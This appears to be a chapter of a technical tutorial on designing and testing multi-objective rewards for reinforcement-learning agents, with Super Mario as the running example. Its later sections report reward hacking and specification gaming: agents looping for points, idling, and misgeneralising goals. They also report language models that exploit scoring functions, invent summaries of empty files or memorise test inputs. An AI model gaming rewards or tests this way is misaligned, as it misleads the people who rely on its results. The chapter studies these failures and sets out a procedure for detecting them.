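Continuity fails when the designer would not accept any risk to a higher objective for the sake of a lower one. In the earlier gamble over 20 coins, a designer who would accept a 0.1% risk of not finishing needed a finishing weight of 9,870. For a risk of one in a million, the weight would have to be nearly 10 million, and for no risk it would have to be infinite.

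Few designers are likely to mean this literally. Almost every detour adds a tiny risk, so an agent with this preference would hardly ever fetch a coin. For designers who do mean it, Bowling and colleagues cite Melvin Hausner's 1953 work, which dropped continuity and replaced the single utility with a list of numbers that an agent can compare lexicographically.

A strict priority can lack a numerical representation even when nothing is uncertain. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard example in 1954. Suppose that time left and distance can each take any value within a range, that time has strict priority, and that a utility function $u$ represents this order. At every time $t$, a run with distance 1 beats a run with distance 0, so there is a gap between

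$u(t, 0)$ and $u(t, 1)$.

Any run with more time left beats both, so the gap for a longer time left lies entirely above this one. Each possible time therefore has its own gap, and each gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. But a continuous range has more points than there are fractions, since we can list all the fractions one by one but not all the points. There aren't enough fractions for all the gaps, so no such $u$ exists.

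Counts avoid this problem. A clock that runs in whole units from 0 to 200 has only 201 readings, so each reading can have its own separate interval on the number line. This is why very large weights could imitate a lexicographic order of whole-number scores. Only the objective with priority has to be a count, and distance could stay continuous.

A single number can give finishing strict priority over coins when ranking single runs, because finishing is either 0 or 1 in each run. This doesn't work for averages, because an agent that randomises between a policy that always finishes and one that never does can have any finishing rate from 0 to 100%. Strict priority for the finishing rate over the average number of coins is therefore a preference that no single number can represent, as in Debreu's example.

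### When the past matters

The remaining condition, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what a reward can express without a record of the past. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of a task that needs such a record. An agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but it doesn't matter which. If the agent knows only its position, no Markov reward gives all four policies that do this a higher value than every other policy.

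A smaller example of theirs is easy to check by hand. Suppose a level has two forks, with the routes rejoining between them, and the designer wants Mario to take the upper route at one fork and the lower route at the other. Let the rewards for the upper and lower routes be $a$ and $b$ at the first fork, and $c$ and $d$ at the second, after any discounting.

| Route | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
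| Upper, then lower | $a + d$ | Yes |
| Lower, then upper | $b + c$ | Yes |
| Upper, then upper | $a + c$ | No |
| Lower, then lower | $b + d$ | No |

The totals for the two acceptable routes add up to $a + b + c + d$, and so do the totals for the other two routes. The acceptable routes therefore can't both have higher totals than both of the others. If the agent's description of its situation includes the route it took at the first fork, the second reward can depend on the first choice, and this limit no longer applies.

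Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are. They generated small random environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward that could express them. The share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

In another, less troubling example of theirs, a designer might care what Mario would do in a bonus room that he never enters. No reward can distinguish two policies that differ only there, because they produce identical runs. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that preferences concern only what happens.

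Expressing an attitude to risk can also require a record of the past. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. If the rewards are coins, taking the square root of the total expresses this caution, because the safe option then scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. But Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of another reward's return. Their proof requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 and covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. If two Markov rewards rank all these sequences the same way, their returns can differ only by a fixed scale and a constant.

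Silver and colleagues' claim that a single reward can represent risk aversion is still correct if the reward may depend on how many coins Mario already has. An earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022), presented its results as a disproof of the hypothesis. That is too strong for risk aversion, which a reward can represent using a running total, but fair for strict priorities over averages, which a single reward cannot represent even with a full record of past play.

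Different discount factors create a similar need. Pitis (2023) shows this in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Suppose a coin is worth 2, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, and a kill is worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.99. If Mario can have either one now, he should take the coin. If he plans now for the same choice 20 steps later, the coin is worth 0.24 and the kill 0.82, so he should plan to take the kill.

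At step 20, a Markov reward that again values the coin at 2 and the kill at 1 would make Mario abandon the plan. For him to keep to it, the reward has to lower the value of a coin relative to a kill at every step, which requires tracking how many steps have passed. Designers who give each reward its own discount factor, as in the simulated football agents mentioned earlier, should expect this problem.

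### Impossible to express, or only hard to specify

These limits do not explain most of the bad rewards in earlier sections. The championship needed a larger finishing weight to keep run D from winning, and the driving rewards needed a larger crash penalty. In each case a suitable single reward existed, but the designers chose the wrong numbers. Abel and colleagues quote a remark by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to put "a meaningful dollar figure" on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A reward vector doesn't remove this difficulty in choosing numbers, because someone still has to decide how bad a scuffed wall is compared with a dropped fork.

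Instructions about what an agent could do, rather than what it does, are an intermediate case. Skalse and Abate give the example of always being able to return to the starting point. They prove that a reward can express such an instruction in any particular environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the layout makes no real difference to the task. A designer might want Mario never to enter a dead end from which he can't get back to the route to the flag. In a level the designer knows well, a penalty for entering each dead end would work. With levels generated by a program, as in the Mario competition, the designer would have to find the dead ends again in each new level.

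How much a reward has to express also depends on what the designer needs from it. Skalse and Abate show that for any policy that always chooses the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy the best. The designer could reward Mario for every action that matches the policy, but a designer who already knew the right action in every situation would have little need to train an agent. Skalse and Abate therefore ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment usually ends with a policy that isn't the best, and the reward must still rank good policies above bad ones.

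For small problems, a computer can determine whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues turn the designer's list of acceptable policies into linear inequalities, similar to those that confident judgements gave for the weights of coins and kills. An efficient algorithm then either finds a reward that satisfies them all or shows that none exists. If none exists, further tuning won't help, and the agent needs a record of the past or a different kind of rule. The method requires a complete description of a finite environment, so it could handle a simplified map of a Mario level with a few forks and dead ends, but not the game as it appears on screen.

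## Training one agent for many weightings

A designer who fixes the weights before training and then dislikes the finished agent has to change them and retrain. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem for a navigation agent that weighs travel time, cost and environmental harm. Its user may put cost first one day and time the next, and each change would require retraining. The alternative is to train one agent for a range of weightings and choose one after seeing the behavior each produces.

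### Which policies are worth learning

If the designer will choose by setting weights, the agent needs only the policies that are best for some weighting. Researchers call these the convex coverage set. A policy $\pi$ belongs to it if there is a weighting $w$ for which

$w \cdot v^{\pi} \ge w \cdot v^{\pi'}$ for every other policy $\pi'$,

where $v^{\pi}$ is the policy's vector of expected returns and the dot stands for a weighted sum. (Yang and colleagues also require that no other policy dominates it, which matters only when some weights are zero.)

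Suppose the agent has six policies, each of which always produces one of the runs A to F. Runs A, B, C and D are each best for some weights, so they are in the set. No positive weights make E or F best, so both are left out, and the designer will never get F from an agent trained this way.

The set shrinks if the designer can narrow the range of weights. If finishing is worth 700, a unit of time is worth 1, and a coin and a kill are each worth between 0 and 5, D drops out of the set. By our calculation, B is best for 46% of the possible pairs of coin and kill values, A for 28% and C for 26%. The designer can then compare three runs without deciding whether a coin is worth 1.5 or 1.6 units of time.

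### Weights as an input

The simplest way to find these policies is to train a separate agent for each weighting, but the number of weightings grows quickly. Five weights that sum to one, in steps of 0.1, already give 1,001 combinations. A single neural network can instead receive the weights along with the state and learn to act differently for different weights.

One step of play can train the network for many weightings, because the weights change how a step scores but not what happens in the game. If Mario spends three time units fetching a coin, he gains reward overall when the weights make a coin worth five time units and loses reward when they make it worth two. Friedman and Fontaine tried this on a simulated particle that had to reach a point on a line quickly and with little fuel. As the weight on time rose, their agent generally arrived sooner and burned more fuel. With all the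 weight on fuel, the best policy is to stay still, and the agent never reached the goal. The designer still has to exclude useless weightings like this one from the range.

### Envelope Q-learning

Yang and colleagues added a way for one weighting to borrow good solutions found under another. Their method, envelope Q-learning, predicts a vector for each action, with the expected return on every objective. Training repeats these steps:

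1. Draw a random weighting and play an episode with it. Usually take the action whose predicted vector has the highest weighted sum, and sometimes a random one.
2. Store every step together with its reward vector.
3. Draw a batch of stored steps and pair each with several new random weightings.
4. For each pair, calculate a target, which is the step's reward vector plus the discounted prediction for the best continuation.
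5. Adjust the network so that its predictions move towards the targets.

The borrowing happens in the search for the best continuation. For a weighting $w$, the target is

$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*, w^*)$,

where $Q$ is the network's predicted vector, $s'$ is the next state, and $a^*$ and $w^*$ are the action and weighting that make $w \cdot Q(s', a^*, w^*)$ as large as possible. The search covers every action and every weighting in the batch.

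Suppose a coin is worth 3 time units under $w$, and the network predicts that the agent will collect 5 more coins in 60 time units, for a total of 3 × 5 − 60 = −45. Under another weighting, where a coin is worth 1 time unit, the agent has found a route that collects 20 coins in 70 time units. That route is worth 3 × 20 − 70 = −10 under $w$, which is higher than −45, so the target uses it. The older method in Yang and colleagues' comparison searches only over actions, so it would have to discover the 20-coin route again under $w$.

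Yang and colleagues train the network to reduce two errors. The first is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the target vector. It keeps the predictions close to returns the agent can really get, but it is hard to minimise because the best policy switches abruptly as the weights change. The second is the difference between the weighted sums of the two vectors. It is closer to what matters, but it is the same for all predicted vectors with the same weighted sum. Training starts with the first error and gradually shifts to the second.

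Yang and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind converge to the best total for every weighting. A neural network only approximates those updates, so they also tested how many policies it finds. In one task, the agent walks down a branching tree to a fruit, and each fruit is best for some weighting of six nutrients. By our calculation from their scores, the envelope method found about 97% of 64 fruits and the older method 84%. With 128 fruits and the same amount of training, these fell to 67% and 52%.

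They also changed the treasure values in Deep Sea Treasure so that every treasure is best for some weighting. Their near-perfect results in that game therefore don't show that the method works with a dent like the one around F.

### The Super Mario experiment

For Mario, Yang and colleagues used a variant in which one network chooses the actions and another predicts the vector of returns. The agent played only the first level, for up to 32,000 training episodes, with 16 copies playing in parallel under different weightings. They tested it on 500 random weightings of the five objectives. It averaged a weighted score of 321, compared with 163 for the older method, although results varied widely between the five training runs.

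Three fixed weightings show where the gain came from.

| Weights | Older method | Envelope method |
|---|---|---|
| Half distance, half time | 317 | 601 |
| Half coins, half enemies | 77 | 233 |
| One fifth for each objective | 302 | 320 |

The two methods score about the same with equal weights, but the envelope agent responds better to lopsided weights. The older agent's equal-weight score of 302 means that its five returns added up to about 1,508. The death reward can't be positive, so the other four returned at least that much in total. If the scores are comparable across tests, playing the same way under the two lopsided weightings would have earned a combined score of at least half that total, or 754. The older agent's actual combined score was only 394, so it would have done better on at least one of them by playing as it did with equal weights. It had learned a useful policy but did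 not use it where it would have scored higher, which is the fault that borrowing is meant to correct.

### Recovering a hidden weighting

An agent that can play under any weights can also search for the weights that suit a new reward. Yang and colleagues gave the trained agent versions of the game that returned only a single number, with no indication of which objective it came from. With the agent's policy network fixed, the program tried different weightings over 100 episodes and moved towards those that earned more.

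| Objective rewarded | Weight recovered for it | Objective with the highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.53 | Distance |
| Time | 0.22 | Avoiding death (0.25) |
| Avoiding death | 0.35 | Avoiding death |
| Coins | 0.70 | Coins |
| Enemies | 0.23 | Coins (0.39) |

The true weight was 1 in each case. Yang and colleagues call this good alignment, but only three of the five answers were correct, though the older method got none right. They say the errors occurred because the agent had not learned the best policies perfectly and because similar weightings can lead to policies with the same returns. In the example with six runs, 28% of the weightings produce A, so seeing that A does well doesn't show which of those weightings is the true one.

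When the reward was the game's own score, the search found weights of 0.37 for distance and 0.23 for time. These weights make this particular agent score well but, like the evolved weights in capture the flag, they don't measure how much a designer values distance for its own sake.

### A Doom agent that takes its goal at test time

An earlier paper, *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2016), tested changing an agent's goal after training in the shooter Doom. At each step, the agent predicts how its ammunition, health and number of kills will change over the next 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps for each of 256 possible actions. It learns by comparing these predictions with what then happens, without using a reward. To choose an action, it multiplies the predicted changes by a list of goal weights and takes the action with the highest total. *Self-Adapting Goals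 Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks* (2019) gives the example of weights of 0.5, 1 and −1 for ammunition, health and kills. This goal gives health twice the weight of ammunition and makes the agent try to avoid attacking enemies.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained one agent on a single goal and two on goals that changed at random between episodes. They then gave all three the same new goals. The table shows averages at the end of an episode, which lasts at most a minute.

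| Goal at test time | Measured | Trained on one goal | Trained on weights from 0 to 1 | Trained on weights from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition 0.5, health 0.5, kills 1 | Kills | 33.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
| Kills only | Kills | 11.5 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| Health only | Health | 2.7 | 77.8 | 69.6 |
| Ammunition 1, health 1, kills −1 | Health | −2.0 | 4.4 | 83.6 |

The single-goal agent had trained on the goal in the first row, and the other two agents came fairly close to its performance there. On the remaining goals, variety in training made a large difference. Under the pacifist goal in the last row, all three agents killed almost nobody, but only the one trained with negative weights also stayed healthy. An agent that accepts any weights as input may still perform well only with the kinds of weights it was trained on.

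Every agent killed fewer monsters when its goal gave weight only to kills than when it also gave weight to health and ammunition. This is probably because the agent predicts only 32 steps ahead, less than four seconds of play, so its predictions don't capture the need for health and ammunition in later kills. A designer who wants as many kills as possible would therefore do better with the mixed goal, which is obvious from comparing the results but not from thinking about what a kill is worth.

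Predicting several measurements also helped the agent learn. In a version of the maze with varied wall textures, an agent that predicted all three measurements averaged 22.6 kills, while one that predicted only kills averaged 10.3. The method won one of the two tracks of a 2016 Doom competition, held on unfamiliar maps, with over 50% more kills than the runner-up. *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018) confirms the win and notes that the agent's goal can change without retraining.

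### Personas for play-testing

Sometimes a designer has no reason to choose one weighting, because players want different things from a game and someone testing a level wants to know how it plays for each of them. *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics* (Holmgård, Green and colleagues, 2018) defines a utility function for each of four imagined players, or personas, of MiniDungeons 2, a turn-based game in which a hero crosses a dungeon to reach an exit.

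The runner wants to get close to the exit and loses 0.01 per step. The monster killer's utility is

$0.7 \times \text{share of monsters killed} + 0.3 \times \text{closeness to the exit}$.

The treasure collector's formula is the same, with treasure in place of monsters, and the completionist's covers every object the hero can collect or kill. Every persona loses 5 for dying. The personas don't share a network, and each uses its own rule to search ahead for good moves. Holmgård and colleagues ran each one 50 times on each of 11 maps.

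| Persona | Monsters killed | Treasure collected | Exit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 46% | 10% | 100% |
| Monster killer | 67% | 7% | 73% |
| Treasure collector | 59% | 35% | 54% |
| Completionist | 66% | 10% | 100% |

The treasure collector gathered by far the most treasure, but in 46% of its games it ran out of computing time before finding a way to the exit. The completionist behaved more like a runner that fights. It collected less treasure and fewer objects overall than the treasure collector, although its formula rewards every object.

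Holmgård and colleagues suspect that the problem is how the formula counts objects. The treasure collector's and completionist's formulas both divide a weight of 0.7 by the total number of objects they count, so each object is worth less when there are more of them, as with coins in a level that has 300. Most maps have 5 to 8 treasures, so each treasure adds between 0.09 and 0.14 to the treasure collector's utility. On a map with 20 objects, each one adds only 0.035 to the completionist's utility, and walking towards the exit is often worth more.

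Fixed goals can also keep a persona in a small part of the level. In *Playtesting* (2021), personas whose goals developed during play interacted with a broader region of the level than personas with fixed goals.

### One agent with many styles

Newer work puts several styles into one agent. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained agents at Sony for two commercial games, with 18 styles of combat in Horizon Forbidden West and five styles of driving in Gran Turismo 7. The reward in their main experiments is

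$r = r_{\text{task}} + \theta_1 r_1 + \dots + \theta_N r_N$,

where the task reward stays fixed, each $r_i$ rewards one style, and the user sets the style weights $\theta_i$ after training. In Horizon, training rescored each stored step under four more sets of style weights. Many combat styles are incompatible, and drawing all 18 weights independently worked poorly, so the team mostly switched on one style at a time. Negative weights can produce new behaviour. The racing agent normally loses reward for wearing out its tyres, and reversing that weight makes it drift through corners.

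Even with a fixed task reward, an agent can give up some chance of completing the task to earn style rewards, because the two are added together. For example, it might fight a strong enemy with a weak weapon, which lowers its chance of winning. To guarantee that the task comes first, the range of the style weights has to be limited. In the Mario example, a finishing reward of 700 ruled out D because a coin and a kill could be worth at most 5 each.

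*RIDGE* (Mohammed Shifan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights according to the state of the game. Its agent plays Crafter, a survival game about gathering materials and making tools, and blends the rewards of an explorer, a survivor, a craftsman and a warrior. For example, the survivor's weight rises when the agent's health or food runs low. The table shows how often three of the agents tested made each of two tools, averaged over three training runs.

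| Agent | Wooden pickaxe | Wooden sword |
|---|---|---|
| Craftsman | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Warrior | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Blended | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The blended agent ranks first when agents are compared by the lower of their two rates, but both specialists beat it on the sum and the product of those rates. Letting the state set the weights helped, since an agent with the same four rewards but equal, fixed weights scored roughly 30 to 50% lower on the game's achievements.

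A designer can also describe a style in words. The language-model agents in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) accept instructions such as attacking many characters, avoiding combat or gathering gold. In two trials, agents with different personas completed different quests on the way to finishing the game. The designer doesn't have to set weights, but no one knows how much safety an agent will give up for more gold. The paper also doesn't claim that its agents faithfully imitate human players.

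### Measuring a whole set of policies

Hypervolume is the usual measure for evaluating all of an agent's policies together. It is the volume of the region between the policies' results and a reference point that is worse than any result of interest. With two objectives and one policy, this is the area of a rectangle.

Teoh and colleagues warn that hypervolume favours objectives with large values. Suppose distance runs from 0 to 3,000 and coins from 0 to 20, with the reference point at −100 for both. One policy covers 3,000 units and collects 5 coins, and another covers 1,500 units and collects all 20.

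| Scale | 3,000 units and 5 coins | 1,500 units and 20 coins |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 325,500 | 192,000 |
| Each coin counted as 100 points | 1,860,000 | 3,360,000 |
| Both objectives rescaled to 0–1, reference point at 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With the original numbers, collecting every coin hardly matters, because it lengthens one side of the rectangle only from 100 to 120, while covering the full distance lengthens the other from 100 to 3,100. Counting each coin as 100 points reverses the order without any change in play.

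Teoh and colleagues therefore rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1 over the best known set of policies for a level. They then divide the agent's hypervolume by that of the best known set, so a score of 1 means the agent matches it. The best known set can come from agents trained on a single level.

The MORL-Generalization benchmark uses this measure to test whether agents can handle many weightings and many environments at once. Its Mario task has the three objectives described earlier (forward movement, coins and game score). It draws training levels at random from the game's 32 stages, excluding stage 3-3, and tests agents on eight stages, including 3-3. GPI-LS, the best of three methods, averaged 0.07 over the middle half of its results.

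That score looks worse than it is, because volumes shrink quickly with three objectives. A single policy that gets 41% of the way on each objective has a volume of only 0.07. GPI-LS and the envelope method both reached 47% of the best known result on a second measure, the average weighted score over random weightings. But performance on stage 3-3 was negligible, although that stage looks like a mixture of stages from training. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had memorised stages instead of learning reusable skills.

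Their finding on single rewards comes mainly from Hopper, the one-legged robot. They trained agents on separate objectives in varied conditions, scored the policies with Hopper's usual single reward, and kept the best one for each test condition. Several of these agents beat SAC, an ordinary algorithm trained on that single reward, by large margins in all six conditions. On a slippery floor, for example, the best policy put more weight on keeping the body upright, while SAC had learned one way of moving for every condition.

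In Teoh and colleagues' experiment, having a varied set of policies to choose from helped, and training on separate objectives is one way to get such a set. SAC got as many attempts as the other agents had policies, but only the other agents could switch to a different policy for each condition. This finding is narrower than the paper's conclusion that a single reward is not enough for this kind of generalisation. The experiment also used the single reward to compare the agents, so that reward expressed the goal well enough to identify the best one.

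### The choice that remains

With any of these methods, someone still has to choose which policy to use. Capobianco and colleagues say that the user should decide the balance between task and style. A Mario designer can make that choice from the agent's results, without looking at the weights, by running the trained agent under a few dozen weightings, discarding the dominated results and comparing the rest in pairs.

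The designer is still choosing a weighting, and the same weighting can produce different outcomes on other levels. Someone who picks C for its 20 kills may get a speed run from the same weights on a level with few enemies. If the number of kills matters most, a threshold would be a more direct way to specify it.

Once a weighting is chosen, training a new agent for it alone may be worthwhile. In the Doom experiment, the agent trained on the widest range of goals made 14% fewer kills on the main goal than the one trained only on that goal.

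## Testing whether the trained agent makes the intended trade-off

Even an agent trained with a single, carefully chosen weighting may make trade-offs that its designer would reject. Sometimes the reward is misspecified, meaning that the highest-scoring behaviour is not the one the designer wanted. In other cases the reward is right, but the training levels never required the agent to tell one objective from another. The total reward can rise during training in both cases, so watching it alone won't reveal either problem.

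### Points that come back

Most people would play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, to finish quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the game in an internal benchmark because its researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. Its score was higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

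*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the problem to reward shaping. The points for targets changed which policy was best, as the carelessly designed progress reward did for the bicycle agent.

Suppose that Mario's coins also reappeared, at 16 points each, and that finishing was worth 1024 points. Then 64 coins would equal the finishing bonus, and Mario could exceed it by collecting three coins a lap for 22 laps. Points for time left would raise the number of coins needed. If Mario could finish with 150 time units left, he would lose 2224 points by staying until the clock ran out, which is the value of 139 coins.

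A larger finishing bonus wouldn't stop the looping, because Mario could circle for coins until just before time ran out, then touch the flag and still get the bonus. He would lose only the points for time left. At 8 points per unit of time, looping raises the total reward whenever it brings in more than one coin every two units.

The same flaw is harder to spot when the repeatable reward seems sensible. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a role-playing game about catching creatures and battling with them. An agent got 2 points for each completed event, such as an important battle, and 2.5 points for restoring one creature from no health to full health. There was no penalty for losing health, so an agent could earn the healing reward repeatedly by losing health and restoring it.

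Agents that started with a creature called Bulbasaur exploited the healing reward. They reached the first milestone, beyond the first gym leader, in 94% of runs, but never reached the second. Agents in the other main versions of the experiment reached the second in 53% to 93% of runs. If the reward function had subtracted as much for losing health as it added for regaining it, losing and regaining health would have earned no net reward.

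The designer can detect a loop by logging the finishing rate separately and plotting where in the level Mario collects his points. Knox and colleagues add a more rigorous check, which compares the suspicious run's total with that of the same run changed as little as possible to remove the unwanted behaviour. If ten laps bring in 30 coins and take 50 time units, they gain 480 points for the coins and lose 400 for the time. The run with the laps scores 80 points more than the same run without them, so the reward probably has a loophole.

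### Doing nothing

An agent can also avoid penalties by not trying. Nguyen (2018), in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, tested this on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must reverse up one side of a valley to gain enough speed to climb out the other. The agent loses 1 point on the time objective for every step, 1 on a second objective each time it accelerates backwards and 1 on a third each time it accelerates forwards. An attempt ends after 100 steps if the car hasn't escaped.

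Nguyen trained agents with six sets of weights. With the three sets that gave time no weight, the agent learned to leave the engine off, which incurred no penalty. In the other three, time had at least half the weight, so the experiment doesn't show how small the weight on time can be before the agent leaves the engine off.

Suppose the car can escape in 60 steps with the engine on throughout. With equal weights on the three objectives, escaping incurs a penalty of 40 points and sitting still for 100 steps incurs 33, so the best policy is to do nothing. Escaping becomes the better choice only when the weight on time exceeds 0.43, with the rest split equally between the two acceleration objectives.

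When each objective is logged separately, an idle agent is easy to recognise because it has perfect scores for fuel and the worst possible time. The designer can find the problem even earlier by comparing the score an idle run would get with that of a slow but successful run. The designer can use the same comparison to catch a time penalty that makes dying early the highest-scoring option, or a program like Murphy's, which paused Tetris just before losing.

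### Objectives that always coincide

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels and learned to get past the enemies and obstacles reliably.

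The team then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still went skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Going to the end and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so training had favoured neither goal.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to find out more about what the agent had learned. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions beside the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them.

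This failure differs from one caused by a wrong weight. An agent trained on a misspecified reward behaves badly and scores well, but the CoinRun agent scored badly in the tests even though its reward described the task correctly. Raising the coin's value from 10 to 100 would not have helped, because it would have raised the reward for reaching the end of every training level by the same amount.

When the team placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the tests, and placing it at random in more levels helped further.

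This can happen even when two goals coincide only partly. In another of the team's games, the agent got a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the tests had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, including the half it didn't need, before opening the last chests.

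Mario's flag is always at the right-hand end of the level, so finishing and moving right coincide. Collecting coins and finishing quickly can coincide too. If every coin in the training levels lies on the fastest route, an agent trained with a coin worth 0.5 time units will behave like one trained with a coin worth 5. The designer can't tell from either agent's runs in those levels how much time it would give up for a coin. Testing that requires levels where coins lie off the fastest route.

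### Flaws that only stronger agents exploit

Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong reward, while a poorer one may settle on something closer to what the designer wanted. Researchers tested this in 2022 by giving agents misspecified rewards and varying the size of the agent's network, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often got more of the reward they trained on but did worse on the true objective. In some cases, agents past a certain level of capability switched to a different kind of behaviour and their performance on the true objective fell sharply, a drop that was hard to predict from the results of weaker agents.

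For example, among the six Mario runs, an agent can't produce run D if it can't survive long enough to collect 95 coins and defeat 45 enemies. Its best run under the championship weights might then be C, which finishes, so the weights would look fine. With further training, the agent could learn to produce D, and it would then stop finishing because D scores higher.

Exploiting a flawed reward is usually called reward hacking or specification gaming, though Knox and colleagues object that both terms blame the agent for correctly optimising the reward it was given. Recent evidence comes mostly from language models and is mixed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. The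 difference may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. METR adds that the tasks may have been harder, or that the software around the model may have mattered.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight tasks that a model could score well on by doing something unintended. In one, the model was asked to summarise an article but the file was empty, and it could pass by inventing a summary. They compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and found that the training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase came from greater capability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them.

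*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though it never disappeared. The gap includes both genuine attempts that break when features interact and deliberate tricks, such as a "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

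These results are compatible, since a weak agent may rely on a shortcut because it can't do the real task, or do the real task badly because it can't find the shortcut. Which happens depends on whether the shortcut is easier than the task, so a designer can't assume that a stronger agent will be safer or riskier.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on Boat Race, a small grid version of the CoastRunners problem. The agent should drive laps and earns a reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn rewards by stepping on and off a single arrow. The researchers recorded a second score, hidden from the agent, for progress around the track.

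| Agent | Reward the agent received | Hidden score for progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no training on the task | 9 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no training on the task | 24 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion parameters, trained on the reward | About 22 | About 0 |

The last two rows have nearly the same reward, but one model drove laps while the others moved back and forth on one arrow. Only the hidden score distinguishes them. The smaller models did not show this gap before training, so training on the reward produced it. In a related task, Çağatan and Zhao prompted a model to explore more, which delayed the unwanted behaviour but didn't prevent it.

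Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that designers can usually correct a reward once they have seen how it fails. They are concerned about very capable agents in complex environments, where designers can't list all the possible failures in advance and the first one could be a catastrophe. A Mario agent can do no harm outside the game, so its designer can safely find flaws by testing.

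### A test procedure

1. Before training, score a dozen hand-picked runs. Include good ones, an idle run, an early death, a loop and a lopsided run like D. Check the order against the designer's confident judgements.
2. During training, log every objective separately, including those that earn no reward. For Mario, always log whether he finished.
3. Plot each objective against the total reward, and save copies of the agent at regular intervals. Look for a total that rises while something the designer cares about gets worse.
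4. When a run looks odd, remove the odd part with as little change as possible and score the run again.
5. Retrain with each weight raised and lowered, several times per setting, and check whether the behaviour changes as expected.
6. Test the agent on new levels where the objectives conflict.
7. Repeat the tests whenever the agent gets better or the levels change.

The first step should also include the earlier check for too much risk. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a driving reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The three outcomes are in the right order, but by our calculation driving earns more on average than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

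For the fifth step, the Pokémon experiments show how informative a large change can be. Pleines and colleagues trained each version five times because results varied widely. An agent normally got 0.005 points for each new place it visited, so an event was worth 400 new places. Without this exploration reward, the agent reached no milestones. With the normal reward, it got past the first gym leader in 97% of runs. With ten times the reward, an event was worth only 40 new places, and the agent rarely beat the gym leader because it explored almost all the time and avoided battles to save steps. Exploration crowded out the other objectives, much as brevity at first crowded out correctness in the language models.

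### Run D under the procedure

Run D fails the first step because the championship weights rank it above A. The designer can therefore tell that the weights are wrong without training an agent.

Suppose the designer skips that step, and the agent shifts during training from runs like C to runs like D.

| Share of runs like D | Average total | Runs that finish | Average coins | Average kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
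| 0% | 2776 | 100% | 12 | 20 |
| 50% | 3093 | 50% | 53.5 | 32.5 |
| 100% | 3410 | 0% | 95 | 45 |

The total, coins and kills all improve, and the total ends 23% higher. Only the finishing rate shows that anything has gone wrong.

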